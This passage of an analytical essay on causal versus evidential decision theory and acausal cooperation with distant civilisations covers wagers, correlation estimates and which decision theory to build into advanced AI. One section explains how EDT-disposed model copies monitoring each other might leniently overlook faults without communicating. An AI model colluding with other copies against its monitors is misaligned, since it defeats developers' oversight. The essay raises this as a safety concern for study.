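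In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) answers a related proof by Adam Elga that CDT cannot both bet sensibly on the laws of nature and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The proof assumes the agent uses the same initial probabilities for both choices. Fusco replies that an agent's probabilities shift as it becomes confident about what it will do. Suppose a good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken or $15 in Secaucus, depending on where it expected the agent to go. An agent 75 per cent confident of staying in Hoboken values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. Once on the bus to Secaucus, the agent becomes confident that the money is there, and going looks better. Fusco's theory permits either choice. But in our example committing is worse at every value of q, so no shift in confidence can make it the better act.

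Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that we should ask what would happen if we did something, rather than what the act would cause. The answers can differ, for instance when two people each press a button and either press alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, disputes that this theory is separate from causal decision theory. On the usual understanding of "would", distant aliens would do the same whatever we did, so Hedden's theory also tells us to refuse.

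Kment concedes more. On his theory, we hold fixed everything our decision does not affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. The theory agrees with EDT if we are certain that the past and the laws determine our choice, and with CDT if we are certain that they don't. Otherwise, it takes a weighted average of the two.

To apply this to the two civilisations, suppose that we are equally likely to commit or refuse, and that the correlation is the same whether or not determinism is true. Committing is then better only if we are more than 80 per cent confident that our choice is determined. At exactly 80 per cent, the assumption that an act is compatible with the past rules out half of the deterministic possibilities, which reduces the weight on determinism to two thirds. The two options are then equally good, because EDT's gain of 0.5, multiplied by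 its weight of two thirds, equals CDT's loss of 1, multiplied by its weight of one third.

If we were certain that the past made our act 99.99 per cent probable but did not determine it, Kment's theory would recommend exactly what CDT recommends. Kment defends this jump, but I find it hard to believe that the last hundredth of a per cent could change whether we should help aliens.

### The Adversarial Offer

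Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer is a problem for CDT that doesn't require perfect correlation. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller, whose predictions are 75 per cent accurate, has already put $3 in each box it predicted the buyer would not take.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2. The boxes contain money with probabilities 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, at least one box has at least a 50 per cent chance of containing $3. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT always recommends buying a box. But whichever box the buyer takes, the seller predicted it 75 per cent of the time. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and the buyer loses an average of $0.25. EDT values buying at this average loss, so it recommends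 declining.

The loss becomes certain if the buyer can pay $0.20 the day before to avoid the offer. A CDT agent foresees that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by neither paying nor buying a box.

Revising one's probabilities while deliberating, as Fusco proposes, does not solve this, because no option still looks best once the agent is sure of choosing it. As the agent becomes confident that it will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If it becomes confident that it will buy nothing, both boxes look full. Tossing a coin would help only if the seller could not predict the toss, and the case stipulates 75 per cent accuracy. The agent also cannot complain, as it could in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor gave other people better options, because it could have refused and lost nothing.

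The correlation in the Adversarial Offer is imperfect, as it would be with aliens, and CDT's expected values are still a poor guide to what the agent will receive. In our example, CDT gives refusing an expected value of 1.05 when q is 0.35, but a civilisation that refuses should expect only 0.3. A causal decision theorist can reply that predicting the result of an act is different from having a reason to do it. The Adversarial Offer makes that reply harder to defend, but it does not show that real aliens are correlated with us at all.

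### The Evidentialist's Wager

None of these cases has ended the dispute, so a reasonable person might give some credence to both theories. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, argue that an altruist in this position should usually follow EDT, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be right. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent uncertain between decision theories should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake according to it.
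2. CDT and EDT can measure what is at stake on the same scale.
3. Correlated agents elsewhere raise the stakes for EDT and leave those for CDT unchanged.

Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. The first box contains one dose, which will save a life. The second contains ten doses if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life. Someone with 1 per cent credence in EDT and 99 per cent in CDT weighs 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in favour of taking only the second box against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of taking both, and so takes both.

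Suppose other agents face the same problem, and our taking one box raises the probability that each of them does too by 1 percentage point. Each agent then adds 0.088 lives to EDT's difference in favour of one box, before we multiply by our credence in EDT. With 1,025 such agents, that difference rises to 99 lives, which at 1 per cent credence in EDT exactly balances CDT's difference of one life in favour of two boxes. With any more agents, we should take one box.

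The same method applies to commitments. Suppose half of all civilisations share our values, so that an average commitment elsewhere is worth 1 unit to us, and that our committing raises our probability that each other civilisation commits by 1 percentage point. Committing loses us 1 unit on either theory. If e is our credence in EDT and N is the number of other civilisations, hedging favours committing when e × 0.01 × N is greater than 1.

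| Credence in EDT | Civilisations needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 200 |
| 10% | more than 1,000 |
| 1% | more than 10,000 |
| One in a million | more than 100 million |

#### Should we hedge, and on what scale?

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with two cases. In the first, the opaque box may contain a million doses of a cure, and the other box contains a stick of gum. Taking only the opaque box seems right. In the second, the visible box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains either nothing or another million doses and a stick of gum. Taking both boxes seems right. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box in each case and CDT recommends taking both, so neither theory alone explains the two judgements, whereas hedging between them explains both.

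"The Evidentialist's Wager" concedes that hedging leads to a regress. We need a further theory to tell us how to hedge between causal and evidential decision theory, and we may be uncertain about that theory too. One rival theory says to follow whichever decision theory we find most plausible, and someone who accepts it has no reason to take the wager.

Comparing value across moral theories is difficult because they may have no common unit. The problem is smaller for CDT and EDT, which disagree about probabilities but can use the same values for outcomes. A critic could still object that this choice of scale lets EDT win automatically. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which it lowers EDT's stakes. An agent takes a box that may hold $20,000 for charity, and can also take a second box that certainly holds $10,000. As in Newcomb's problem, the first box is full only if a predictor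 expected the agent to take it alone. An evil twin makes the same choice with half the money and gives it to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT and $4,800 under EDT, compared with $9,600 under EDT without the twin. EDT therefore need not win, but MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare in a large universe, so in practice it nearly always would.

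#### Fanaticism

In an infinite universe, the wager requires almost no credence in EDT. One leading way to compare infinite worlds is to compare larger and larger regions around us. As the regions grow, EDT's stakes increase without limit while CDT's stay the same, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough to favor the act EDT recommends. Awkwardly, this method sometimes ranks one world above another that contains the same people at the same levels of welfare. MacAskill and colleagues reply that those who reject the method will probably have to leave many infinite worlds unranked.

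Letting a tiny credence override near certainty looks fanatical. The same rule would have us follow an even less plausible theory on which the stakes were even higher. Oesterheld's comparison with a box containing many blue balls does not answer this objection, because whether EDT is right does not vary from alien to alien. If CDT is right, the correlation between our choice and the aliens' choices gives us no reason to commit, however many aliens there are.

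A better defence is that credence in EDT should not be tiny, given how many informed people accept it or something like it. At 10 per cent credence, a thousand civilisations are enough for the wager to favour acting, and acting on a 10 per cent chance is ordinary prudence. Someone can accept the wager at that level and still refuse to act on a one-in-a-million credence.

#### Evil twins

The wager also assumes that the correlations help us on balance. Some agents might tend to refuse when we commit, and others might commit when we do but serve values we abhor. If these agents exactly cancelled out the helpful ones, only our own act would matter under EDT. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If harmful correlations were more common, the stakes under EDT would still be high, but EDT would recommend the opposite.

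This reply is incomplete because the decision depends on what we should expect, not on the actual balance. Suppose our commitment leads 10,000 more civilisations to commit, and each of those commitments is worth 1 or −1 to us. If 50.5 per cent are helpful, we gain 100 units, and if 50.5 per cent are harmful, we lose 100. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely expects no gain, so committing isn't worth the one unit we give up. At 51 per cent confidence in the helpful majority, the expected gain is 2 units, which is enough for someone certain of EDT, but someone with 1 per cent credence in EDT would count it as only 0.02.

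More research may not help, because it could change the correlations it was meant to measure. If we found that agents with our values were in the majority, agents with opposite values who did the same research would find that they were in the minority. They would then be reasoning from different evidence, so our choice would tell us less about theirs.

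## Are we correlated with agents who want different things?

Even under EDT or UDT, a commitment is justified only if our choice is evidence about what agents with different values will choose. Agents who share our values would mostly use their resources as we want anyway, so we lose when they make the same commitment. Researchers who agree about decision theory still disagree about how strongly our choices correlate with those of agents who have different values.

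### Where the gain disappears

In the two-civilisation example, the other civilisation commits with probability 0.6 if we commit and 0.1 if we refuse. The table lowers the 0.6 and keeps the 0.1 fixed.

| They commit if we do | Difference | We commit | We refuse | Gain from committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
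| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.55 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1 |

Under EDT, the gain from committing disappears when the difference is one third. With no difference, committing is worse by 1 under both EDT and CDT. The threshold is the same under UDT, both here and in the version where a draw leaves only one civilisation able to help.

With many civilisations, as in Nguyen and Aldred's model, the ratio between the correlations matters more than their strength. Suppose 1,000 other civilisations share our values and another 1,000 have the values our commitment would serve. Suppose also that our committing makes each civilisation in the first group 1 percentage point more likely to commit. We should then expect ten more of them to commit, which loses us 10 units, and our own commitment loses us 1 more. Our gain depends on how strongly we are correlated with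 the second group.

| Correlation with agents of other values, as a share of that with agents of our own | Extra commitments that serve us | Gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 30 | 19 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 33% | 3.3 | 10 | −1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | −8 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −11 |

In this example, we break even at a relative correlation of about 37 per cent. With more civilisations in both groups, that figure falls towards one third but never below it. It would also be lower if others gained more for each unit we gave up. If the two sets of values are equally common, a relative correlation of 10 per cent is high enough for a trade in which others gain more than ten units for each one we give up, but not for one in which they gain three.

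### One argument for every set of values

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* gives a reason to expect a high ratio: the argument for cooperating is almost the same whatever one values. Some people who care about the far future mainly want to bring about good things, and others mainly want to prevent suffering. Both groups can follow the same steps to the conclusion that they should help each other. If one person acts on the argument, that should be about equally good evidence that others will, whichever group they belong to. Finnveden adds that people in both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, which makes the argument more robust.

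This could change a decision. Suppose faction A is competing with faction B for influence, and a supporter of A can put resources either into the struggle or into a goal both factions share, such as preventing a catastrophe. Choosing the shared goal weakens A a little on this planet. But somewhere else there is probably a supporter of B who faces the reverse choice and is reasoning about it in a similar way. If that supporter also chooses the shared goal, A gains influence there, and both factions benefit from the extra work on the shared goal.

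Finnveden also gives an opposing argument. Most of our evidence about how readily people act on ECL comes from watching what other people do. Our own decision may therefore be additional evidence mainly about agents who are especially similar to us, and shared values may be part of that similarity. These agents could be a fairly broad class who resemble us in a few important ways. They need not be exact copies, which are too rare to account for most of our influence.

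Taking both arguments into account, Finnveden guesses that one's choice is at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share one's own. If so, one should give those people's values at least 10 per cent as much weight as one's own. This figure is an intuitive lower bound, and it doesn't settle whether to commit or share. At exactly 10 per cent, committing loses us 8 units in the table above. In Nguyen and Aldred's model with a million agents, the expected amount going to our values if we share would fall from about $30 to less than $7, compared with $21 if we keep the dollar.

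The guess is about humans and distant people much like them, whose minds and circumstances are more like ours than most aliens' are. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL recommended giving the values of randomly chosen aliens more than half the weight of our own. In our example, half the weight would be enough but a quarter would not.

A weaker correlation matters less if the values are very common. Our influence when we promote a goal is proportional to the number of agents who share it, weighted by their power, multiplied by our average correlation with them. Finnveden supposes that ten times as many agents share our view of suffering as share our idea of a good future, because good futures may depend on many details peculiar to humans. If those agents are on average half as correlated with us, work against suffering becomes five times as valuable as before. A civilisation unsure about its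 correlations might therefore do better to commit to a few goals that many kinds of agent are likely to have.

### Do correlated agents share our values?

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) expects the ratio to be low. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably of advanced superintelligences too. The essay sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If that is right, an agent can accept EDT and still have little reason to serve anyone else's values.

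Jim Buhler had set out a similar case in a post that he came to regard as superseded by DiGiovanni's better version. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues as follows:

1. Two agents' decisions are correlated only if the agents accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence.
2. When two agents meet all these conditions, the most likely reason is a shared origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture.
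3. An origin that makes agents reason alike probably also has a large influence on what they value.
4. The agents correlated with us are therefore not a representative sample of everyone willing to cooperate, and tend to share our values.

Buhler supports the second step with a comparison from biology. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor, and convergent evolution is a much rarer explanation. He also imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, either against herself as she was before lunch or against a random cooperator from somewhere in the universe. Her earlier self seems far more likely to make the same choice as she does.

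That is surely true, but it doesn't show that most of the agents correlated with Alice resemble her so closely, because strangers may greatly outnumber near-copies. If a near-copy is a thousand times more likely than a stranger to be correlated with her, but there are a million strangers for every near-copy, then she is correlated with a thousand strangers for every near-copy she is correlated with. The biological comparison also applies less well beyond the horizon. As far as anyone knows, we share no common ancestor with distant civilisations, so any that reason as we do came to do so independently. The third step seems harder to answer. Whatever led a distant species to reason like us, such as living in groups or raising children slowly, may also have led it to similar values.

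Buhler emphasizes how fragile correlations are. Someone's response to an argument can depend on their mood or on who presents it, so even two versions of the same person on different days may not decide alike. But this also weakens our correlation with agents who share our values. It lowers the proportion of correlated agents who have other values only if it affects those agents more. Buhler also allows that the gains might still be large if correlated agents with other values were a tiny proportion of an enormous number of agents. That concedes too much, because a larger number multiplies the losses as well.

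Buhler's other objection is that we don't know which values to serve. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred suggest that agents may fall into clusters, with correlations inside each cluster but not between them. They hope that the values in our cluster will be roughly representative of some larger group whose values are easier to guess, such as all civilisations that arose by evolution. Buhler sees no reason to expect this. An agent with different values could become correlated with Alice in only a few specific ways, and we don't know which values those ways favour. Finding out would take such accurate simulations that the resources needed to run them could cancel out the gains from cooperating. He concludes that Alice should keep pursuing her own goals unless somebody produces good evidence about the other agents' values.

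Buhler warned that the post stated these views more strongly than he held them, and that it may not reflect what he thinks now. DiGiovanni has said that the scepticism in the 2025 essay "basically holds up", though other questions now seem more important.

### Can anyone make the abstract commitment?

Nguyen and Aldred's abstract commitment to serve everyone's combined values might raise the ratio, because agents who want very different things could all make the same commitment. In a comment, DiGiovanni questioned whether anyone can make this commitment, since a later self's choice to honour it would not be evidence about what others chose at the earlier stage. He still thought the proposal made ECL more plausible, and admitted that the matter is philosophically confusing.

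A person could try to influence their later self more crudely, for example by spending time in communities with different values. This might change their values irreversibly, whereas an idealised agent could add a condition restoring its old values if the argument for the change turned out to be confused. DiGiovanni also points out that the more specific the plan is, the less likely distant agents are to face a similar decision. The result may also fall far short of the commitment the person wanted to make.

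Following UDT would solve the problem only if the later self also followed it. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should expect this when the later self would do better by refusing, just as the hitchhiker would do better by not paying once he reaches the cash machine. DiGiovanni cares only about the real world and finds no independent reason to make consistent choices over time, so he does not accept the usual justification for acting on possibilities one knows to be false.

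Nguyen and Aldred have a good reply for civilisations. In their view, working now to make future AI systems cooperate is itself a recognisable act, and it places us among the civilisations that genuinely try to cooperate. Some of these will fail, but all of them benefit from those that succeed. Our attempt is therefore evidence about other attempts made at a similar stage. The later choice needn't be correlated with anything, provided the attempt causally makes a cooperative successor more likely.

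An unreliable attempt might then still be worthwhile. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing a successor that cooperates, and our making an attempt raises the probability of the other civilisation making one by 0.5. Our expected loss is 0.1 and our expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.15. The attempt is worth 0.05 units before we subtract the effort it takes.

DiGiovanni's objection remains stronger against individuals, but it also has some force against civilisations that have to choose a particular method. Nguyen and Aldred accept that civilisations will make different amounts of effort, so there is no single class that a civilisation either joins or doesn't. They advise people today to leave most of the details to the future and to choose acts that would help a broad range of agents while giving up little of what they want themselves.

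### Correlations that nobody can check

Measuring the correlation would help, but Martín Soto argues that there may be nothing to measure. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that know each other's code but can't work out what the other will do. Alice notices that they have a similar structure, so she thinks they will probably choose alike. To act on this, she needs to estimate how likely Bob is to cooperate if she does, and how likely if she doesn't. She will make only one of those choices, so she can never test the other estimate. With distant aliens, we can't test either estimate, because we never see what they do.

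Capable agents should come to agree about mathematics, since their mistakes will eventually hurt them. Soto thinks they face much weaker pressure to agree on the rules of thumb they use to reason about choices nobody makes. Two agents could agree about everything they can check and still disagree about what would happen if Alice cooperated.

In one of his examples, Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. Her rules of thumb lead her to expect that it would make him less cooperative, so she doesn't commit. Bob expects that he would have responded well. They fail to cooperate, and neither learns that the other saw things differently. Talking might not help, because if Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate if he says "coconut", he still has to use his own rules of thumb to estimate how a program that produced that sentence will behave.

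Such a disagreement can prevent a trade even if each side's estimate is reasonable. Finnveden notes that, to find terms everyone will accept, an agent has to estimate how much influence the others think they have. If each unit one side gives up is worth three to the other, his condition for a two-party trade is that the product of the two influences exceeds one ninth. If we put our influence over the aliens at 0.5 and they put theirs over us at 0.2, the product is 0.1, so no terms will satisfy both sides.

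Soto's remedy applies to people who share goals but disagree about a correlation. Suppose humans are deciding whether to spend resources on paperclips in the hope that a distant paperclip-maximising AI spends some on human happiness. One researcher thinks this would raise the probability of the AI's helping from 0.3 to 0.9, and another thinks it would hardly change it. Soto would rather compare the methods that produced these estimates than average the numbers. The researchers can try both methods on many mathematical questions with checkable answers, and rely more on the method that predicts better. A more thorough version would pool all their methods from the start and let them learn together, but this would take much more computing.

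This assumes that a method that succeeds on questions with answers will also do well on questions without them. A method trained on enough mathematics might also reveal what the distant AI does, which would remove any influence over it. Soto expects the remedy to be hard to implement but thinks it is the best we can hope for. It would give us a better-founded estimate, but the aliens would need to reach a compatible one without our help. Soto also mentions that agents could occasionally cooperate at random to find out how others respond, but that can't work beyond the horizon, where nobody sees the response.

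jessicata (2026) goes further in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, claiming that there is no well-posed question about what would be true if a program gave an output that it does not give. FDT has to answer such questions, so jessicata concludes that nobody can adequately formalise it. The argument is not aimed at UDT or at evidential theories that allow uncertainty about logic. An evidential agent needs only the probabilities it assigns before it knows what it will do. It can always assign these, but for Soto's reasons another careful agent might assign very different ones. Committing gains us 0.5 if we put the difference our commitment makes at 0.5, but loses us 0.7 if we put it at 0.1, and there may be no mistake that anyone could find in either estimate.

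### Effects on aliens we cannot imagine

These estimates also leave out possibilities we have not thought of. We can describe evil twins, who respond to our commitment by doing harm, but a very large universe may also contain agents so strange that our choices are correlated with theirs in ways we could never guess. The results could be extremely good or extremely bad. Philosophers call someone clueless about an act if they cannot even roughly estimate its overall effect.

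Nguyen and Aldred reply that ignoring ECL doesn't avoid the problem. Choosing to work on farm animal welfare instead is correlated with the same strange agents, and its unknown effects could be just as large. They think it would be odd to assume these effects cancel out when we aim only at causal results but not when we aim at acausal ones. A comment on the FAQ's other copy, *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, adds that someone who would be clueless if acausal influence existed, and who thinks it might exist, is probably clueless overall.

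One could respond by betting that there is no acausal influence, since we can tell which acts are good only if there is none. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with this because anyone who always assumed they could understand the world would have to make many other bets that seem just as doubtful.

I think the reply succeeds against anyone with universe-wide values who cites cluelessness as a reason to prefer causal projects, but it doesn't give us a reason to commit. Buhler argues that there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to get a trade right, and quotes Carlsmith's suspicion that any attempt based on our present understanding will look misguided later, even if the decision theory behind it is correct. An evidential agent can't treat refusing to commit as neutral, because that is also evidence about what other agents do. But it knows much more about what a unit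 of its own values is worth than about what it would get in return for giving one up.

The difficulty is worse for someone who thinks, as DiGiovanni does, that we shouldn't assign exact probabilities to such things. Suppose we can say only that our commitment raises the probability of the aliens' committing by between 0.05 and 0.5. Committing could then be anywhere from 0.85 worse than refusing to 0.5 better. Under a rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so we may either commit or refuse. If we instead used the midpoint of the range, 0.275, as a single figure, committing would be worse by 0.175. To favour committing, we would need some reason to think the true figure is above one third.

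## Which decision theory to want in an advanced AI

The AI systems a civilisation builds would do most of what it could ever do for distant aliens, so how those systems make decisions may matter more than how their builders do. People who think cooperation with aliens is worthwhile still disagree about what kind of AI to build. Nobody has a complete decision theory to give an AI, and a disposition that helps with aliens could cause trouble among copies of an AI on Earth.

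### Why the starting theory could last

An AI that starts with CDT and can rewrite itself would become son-of-CDT, which does nothing to benefit agents it cannot causally influence and has no reason to build a successor that would. An AI that starts with EDT and shares our beliefs in the two-civilisation example would bind its successors to cooperate. Two AIs with the same goals and evidence but different initial decision theories could therefore treat aliens differently for as long as they or their successors last.

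Greater intelligence would not necessarily lead a CDT system to switch to EDT. The system could understand every argument for EDT, and even predict that civilisations with evidential AI receive more help, and still calculate that switching would leave it 1 unit worse off.

This assumes that the theory is a fixed rule the system uses to judge changes to itself. Today's language models have no such fixed rule. They express views about decision problems, and those views can change with their instructions. Such a system might give up CDT after hearing a good argument, as people sometimes do, or hedge between theories, as in the Evidentialist's Wager. Lock-in is more likely if design or training turns an early opinion into a fixed rule, or if the system makes irreversible decisions before it reconsiders.

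Builders also don't have to give an AI the decision theory they accept themselves. A causal decision theorist would choose a design for its effects, and could want an AI that pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because drivers who examine the AI will then rescue it. An evidential decision theorist would want the same. The two could agree on most of the design and still disagree about whether the AI should serve aliens who will never examine anything we build.

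### Building in cooperation

Nguyen and Aldred think we should try hard to ensure that powerful AI systems take part in ECL. They include misaligned systems, meaning those that do not want what their builders intended. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, they describe three ways in which a civilisation could lose its chance to influence this:

1. It builds a misaligned AI and can no longer change it.
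2. Its AI follows the intentions of the people in charge, but those people do not want it to consider ECL.
3. Its AI has the right values but makes grave errors when it starts to think about ECL, a subject far from its training.

The case for acting soon depends on views about decision theory not converging, because early work would change little if every capable system eventually reached the same conclusion about ECL. CDT reproduces itself, which is one reason to doubt convergence, at least for systems that follow a fixed theory.

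A misaligned AI that took ECL seriously might also treat us better. Finnveden suggests it could leave humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. This would require some distant agents to value preserving civilisations like ours more than other uses of the same resources. The AI's trades could benefit distant civilisations too. But Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which changes to a possibly misaligned system would do more good than harm.

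In reply to a reader, Nguyen suggested some ideas but was not very excited about the existing ones. One suggestion is to give an AI goals with diminishing returns. A system that values its thousandth galaxy much less than its first gives up little by using later ones to benefit others, so it has more to gain from trade. Developers could also test how a system's views on decision theory change with its training and general ability. Nguyen has no firm view on which theory an AI should use beyond "probably not CDT", and thinks it may be easier to settle what a system should do in particular problems than to choose a whole theory.

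Some cooperation might have to begin before advanced AI exists. Nguyen finds it plausible that we should cooperate with civilisations at our stage. If we succeed in aligning our AI and they fail, our AI would give some weight to their values, in the hope that theirs would do the same for us if the results were reversed. An EDT civilisation would have to commit before it learned the result, as in the earlier case of a draw that only one civilisation wins. Nguyen is unsure whether people need to make the commitment now.

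Even if the arguments for ECL are sound, effort spent on making AI cooperate with aliens might reduce the chance of aligning it, as Nguyen and Aldred concede.

### Leaving the question to the AI

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, would not build a decision theory into an AI for this purpose. Commenting on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Dai argued that decision theory has too many open problems for humans to solve in time. An AI that used a theory of our choosing could make enormously consequential decisions on a mistaken basis, including whether and how to cooperate. Dai would rather make the AI philosophically competent and let it use its superior intellect to solve decision theory before making such decisions.

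The gaps described above in UDT, FDT and son-of-EDT support Dai. Someone could be confident that cooperation is right and still be unable to write a rule that safely produces it.

Suppose committing now is 0.5 better than refusing if the evidential case for cooperation is sound, and 1 worse if it is not. For someone 80 per cent confident in the case, the expected value of committing now is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.2 more than refusing. An AI that was certain to find the right answer would commit only if the case was sound, so waiting for it is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, if we keep our influence over the aliens in the meantime. Waiting is therefore better unless we are more likely than not to lose that influence. At 50 per cent confidence, committing now is worth −0.25, so waiting is better however likely we are to lose our influence.

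These figures make waiting look better than it is, because they assume an AI that never gets the answer wrong. Developers also have no obvious way to check that an AI is competent in this field. They can test whether it knows what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, but philosophers disagree about whether that recommendation is right.

Nguyen largely agrees with Dai but worries about "silly path-dependencies". If a system's first opinions about decision theory come from an accident of training, it may judge the arguments in a way that favours those opinions. Aiming for competence therefore still requires some attention to the theory the system starts with.

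### Delaying commitments and dangerous knowledge

A capable AI could do lasting damage before it became wise. Finnveden warns that people or AI systems might rush into commitments because they believe they are in a commitment race, and that they might learn too much too early. An evidential AI that worked out what distant civilisations do could destroy the gains its builders hoped for. Finnveden says no formalised decision theory is immune to harm from information. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is immune, but they have not fully formalised it.

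Finnveden tentatively suggests keeping early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. He also sees a possible benefit in spreading knowledge of ECL, since premature commitments are often uncooperative gambles and an agent that accepted ECL might have a reason to avoid them. But careless thinking about the subject could make premature commitments more likely, since they arise when agents learn and commit in the wrong order.

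Nguyen's advice partly conflicts with this. A future AI might do something that weakens its correlation with other agents before it discovers ECL, so Nguyen suggests making it aware of the danger early. Nguyen acknowledges that there may be no rush if correlation or updatelessness works differently, or that the loss may be negligible.

The two kinds of advice are compatible if an AI can understand the general argument without calculating what any particular civilisation does. Only calculating a civilisation's choice removes the AI's influence over that choice. An AI can hardly be kept completely ignorant of the argument, because current language models can already discuss acausal cooperation at length. A more practical restriction would stop a system from making binding commitments or modelling particular aliens on its own initiative.

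An updateful evidential civilisation may lose influence while it waits. Fixing only the rule its successors will use would reduce that loss, but this is still the kind of early commitment that worries Finnveden.

### Causal reasoning as a safeguard

Evidential reasoning could also help AI systems cooperate against the people supervising them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of its language model, gives this as a reason to measure a model's decision theory. Models disposed towards EDT might cooperate with one another without direct interaction, which could make it harder to use them to monitor themselves.

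Suppose one copy of a model checks another's work, and each copy aims for high scores for itself. A monitor that follows causal decision theory has no reason to overlook a fault unless doing so causes an outcome it prefers. A monitor that follows evidential decision theory might treat its own leniency as evidence that other copies will be lenient towards it. If the copies are similar enough, this reasoning could work even when developers block messages between them. On this argument, a developer should prefer causal reasoning at least until it has better means of supervision, even if causal decision theory is the wrong theory of rational choice.

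Anthropic also points out that other agents might find it easier to cooperate with models disposed towards EDT. The same disposition that weakens monitoring could help AI systems acting for different people avoid damaging conflicts.

CDT would be an incomplete safeguard. If all the copies want the same outcome in the world, instead of each wanting its own reward, a monitor that follows CDT may let a fault pass because doing so helps bring that outcome about, even if the copies' decisions are uncorrelated. Son-of-CDT could also cooperate with its own later copies while still refusing to help distant aliens, which would give up the possible gains from cooperating with aliens without fully preventing collusion among copies.

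A civilisation that reasons evidentially may be able to make the commitment through an AI that uses CDT. Following Schwarz's suggestion of changing what an agent wants, the civilisation could build the AI to care about what the relevant aliens value. Its decision to build such an AI would still be evidence about what similar civilisations build. But the builders would have to specify the aliens' values, or a method for estimating them, and a CDT system might never correct a mistake about whom the commitment should benefit.

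### What cooperation might be worth

Three people who have worked on ECL have given numbers for its importance, but all three are personal guesses and measure different things. Nguyen and Aldred say the question deserves its own detailed report, which does not yet exist.

Finnveden guesses that ECL makes work on how misaligned AI treats alien civilisations 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. This is not an estimate of the work's total value or of how it compares with alignment. It also depends heavily on his intuition that we would care somewhat about aliens' values even without ECL. Raising the weight given to those values from 0.2 to 0.3 would multiply the value of helping aliens by 1.5, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 would multiply it by 10. If the starting weight were zero, the multiple would be undefined.

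In conversation, Oesterheld compared two universes. In one, agents in situations like his act on ECL whatever their values. In the other, none of them do, but those who share his values have more resources. He estimated that he would be indifferent between the two if they had 1.5 to 5 times as much. In Nguyen and Aldred's model with a million agents, sharing was like multiplying our side's resources by about 1.4, slightly below Oesterheld's range.

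Paul Christiano compared ECL with alignment in two emails that Nguyen and Aldred paraphrase. He guessed that working out what ECL recommends and building a suitable AI might be 20 per cent as good as building an aligned one, on average, with a reasonable chance that the true figure was close to 0 or 100 per cent. He also guessed that the work might be 20 per cent as tractable as alignment. Multiplying the two gives 4 per cent, and he mentioned that ECL could add value to aligned AI in other ways. His overall guess was 5 to 10 per cent of the value of alignment. He was comparing an angel who reveals all the relevant answers about ECL with one who reveals all the relevant answers about alignment.

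Christiano later said that both 20 per cent figures seemed too low. Raising each to 30 per cent would give a product of 9 per cent, and raising each to 40 per cent would give 16 per cent. Nguyen and Aldred report no revised total.

These guesses don't imply that alignment is unimportant. ECL might give us some reason to value what a misaligned AI would do with its resources, if distant AI systems that accept ECL have similar goals. Finnveden thinks this is unlikely to halve the value of preventing misalignment. We may be too different from such systems to influence them, and many of them may have no universe-wide values or no interest in ECL. The guesses also assume the kind of correlations that DiGiovanni and Buhler doubt, so a reader who shares their doubts should guess much lower.

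### What language models do

Researchers can already observe how AI systems handle the problems on which the theories disagree. The results mostly come from short written questions, and the models keep changing, but the results give some idea of how AI systems make decisions when their developers haven't chosen a decision theory for them.

#### Questions like Newcomb's problem

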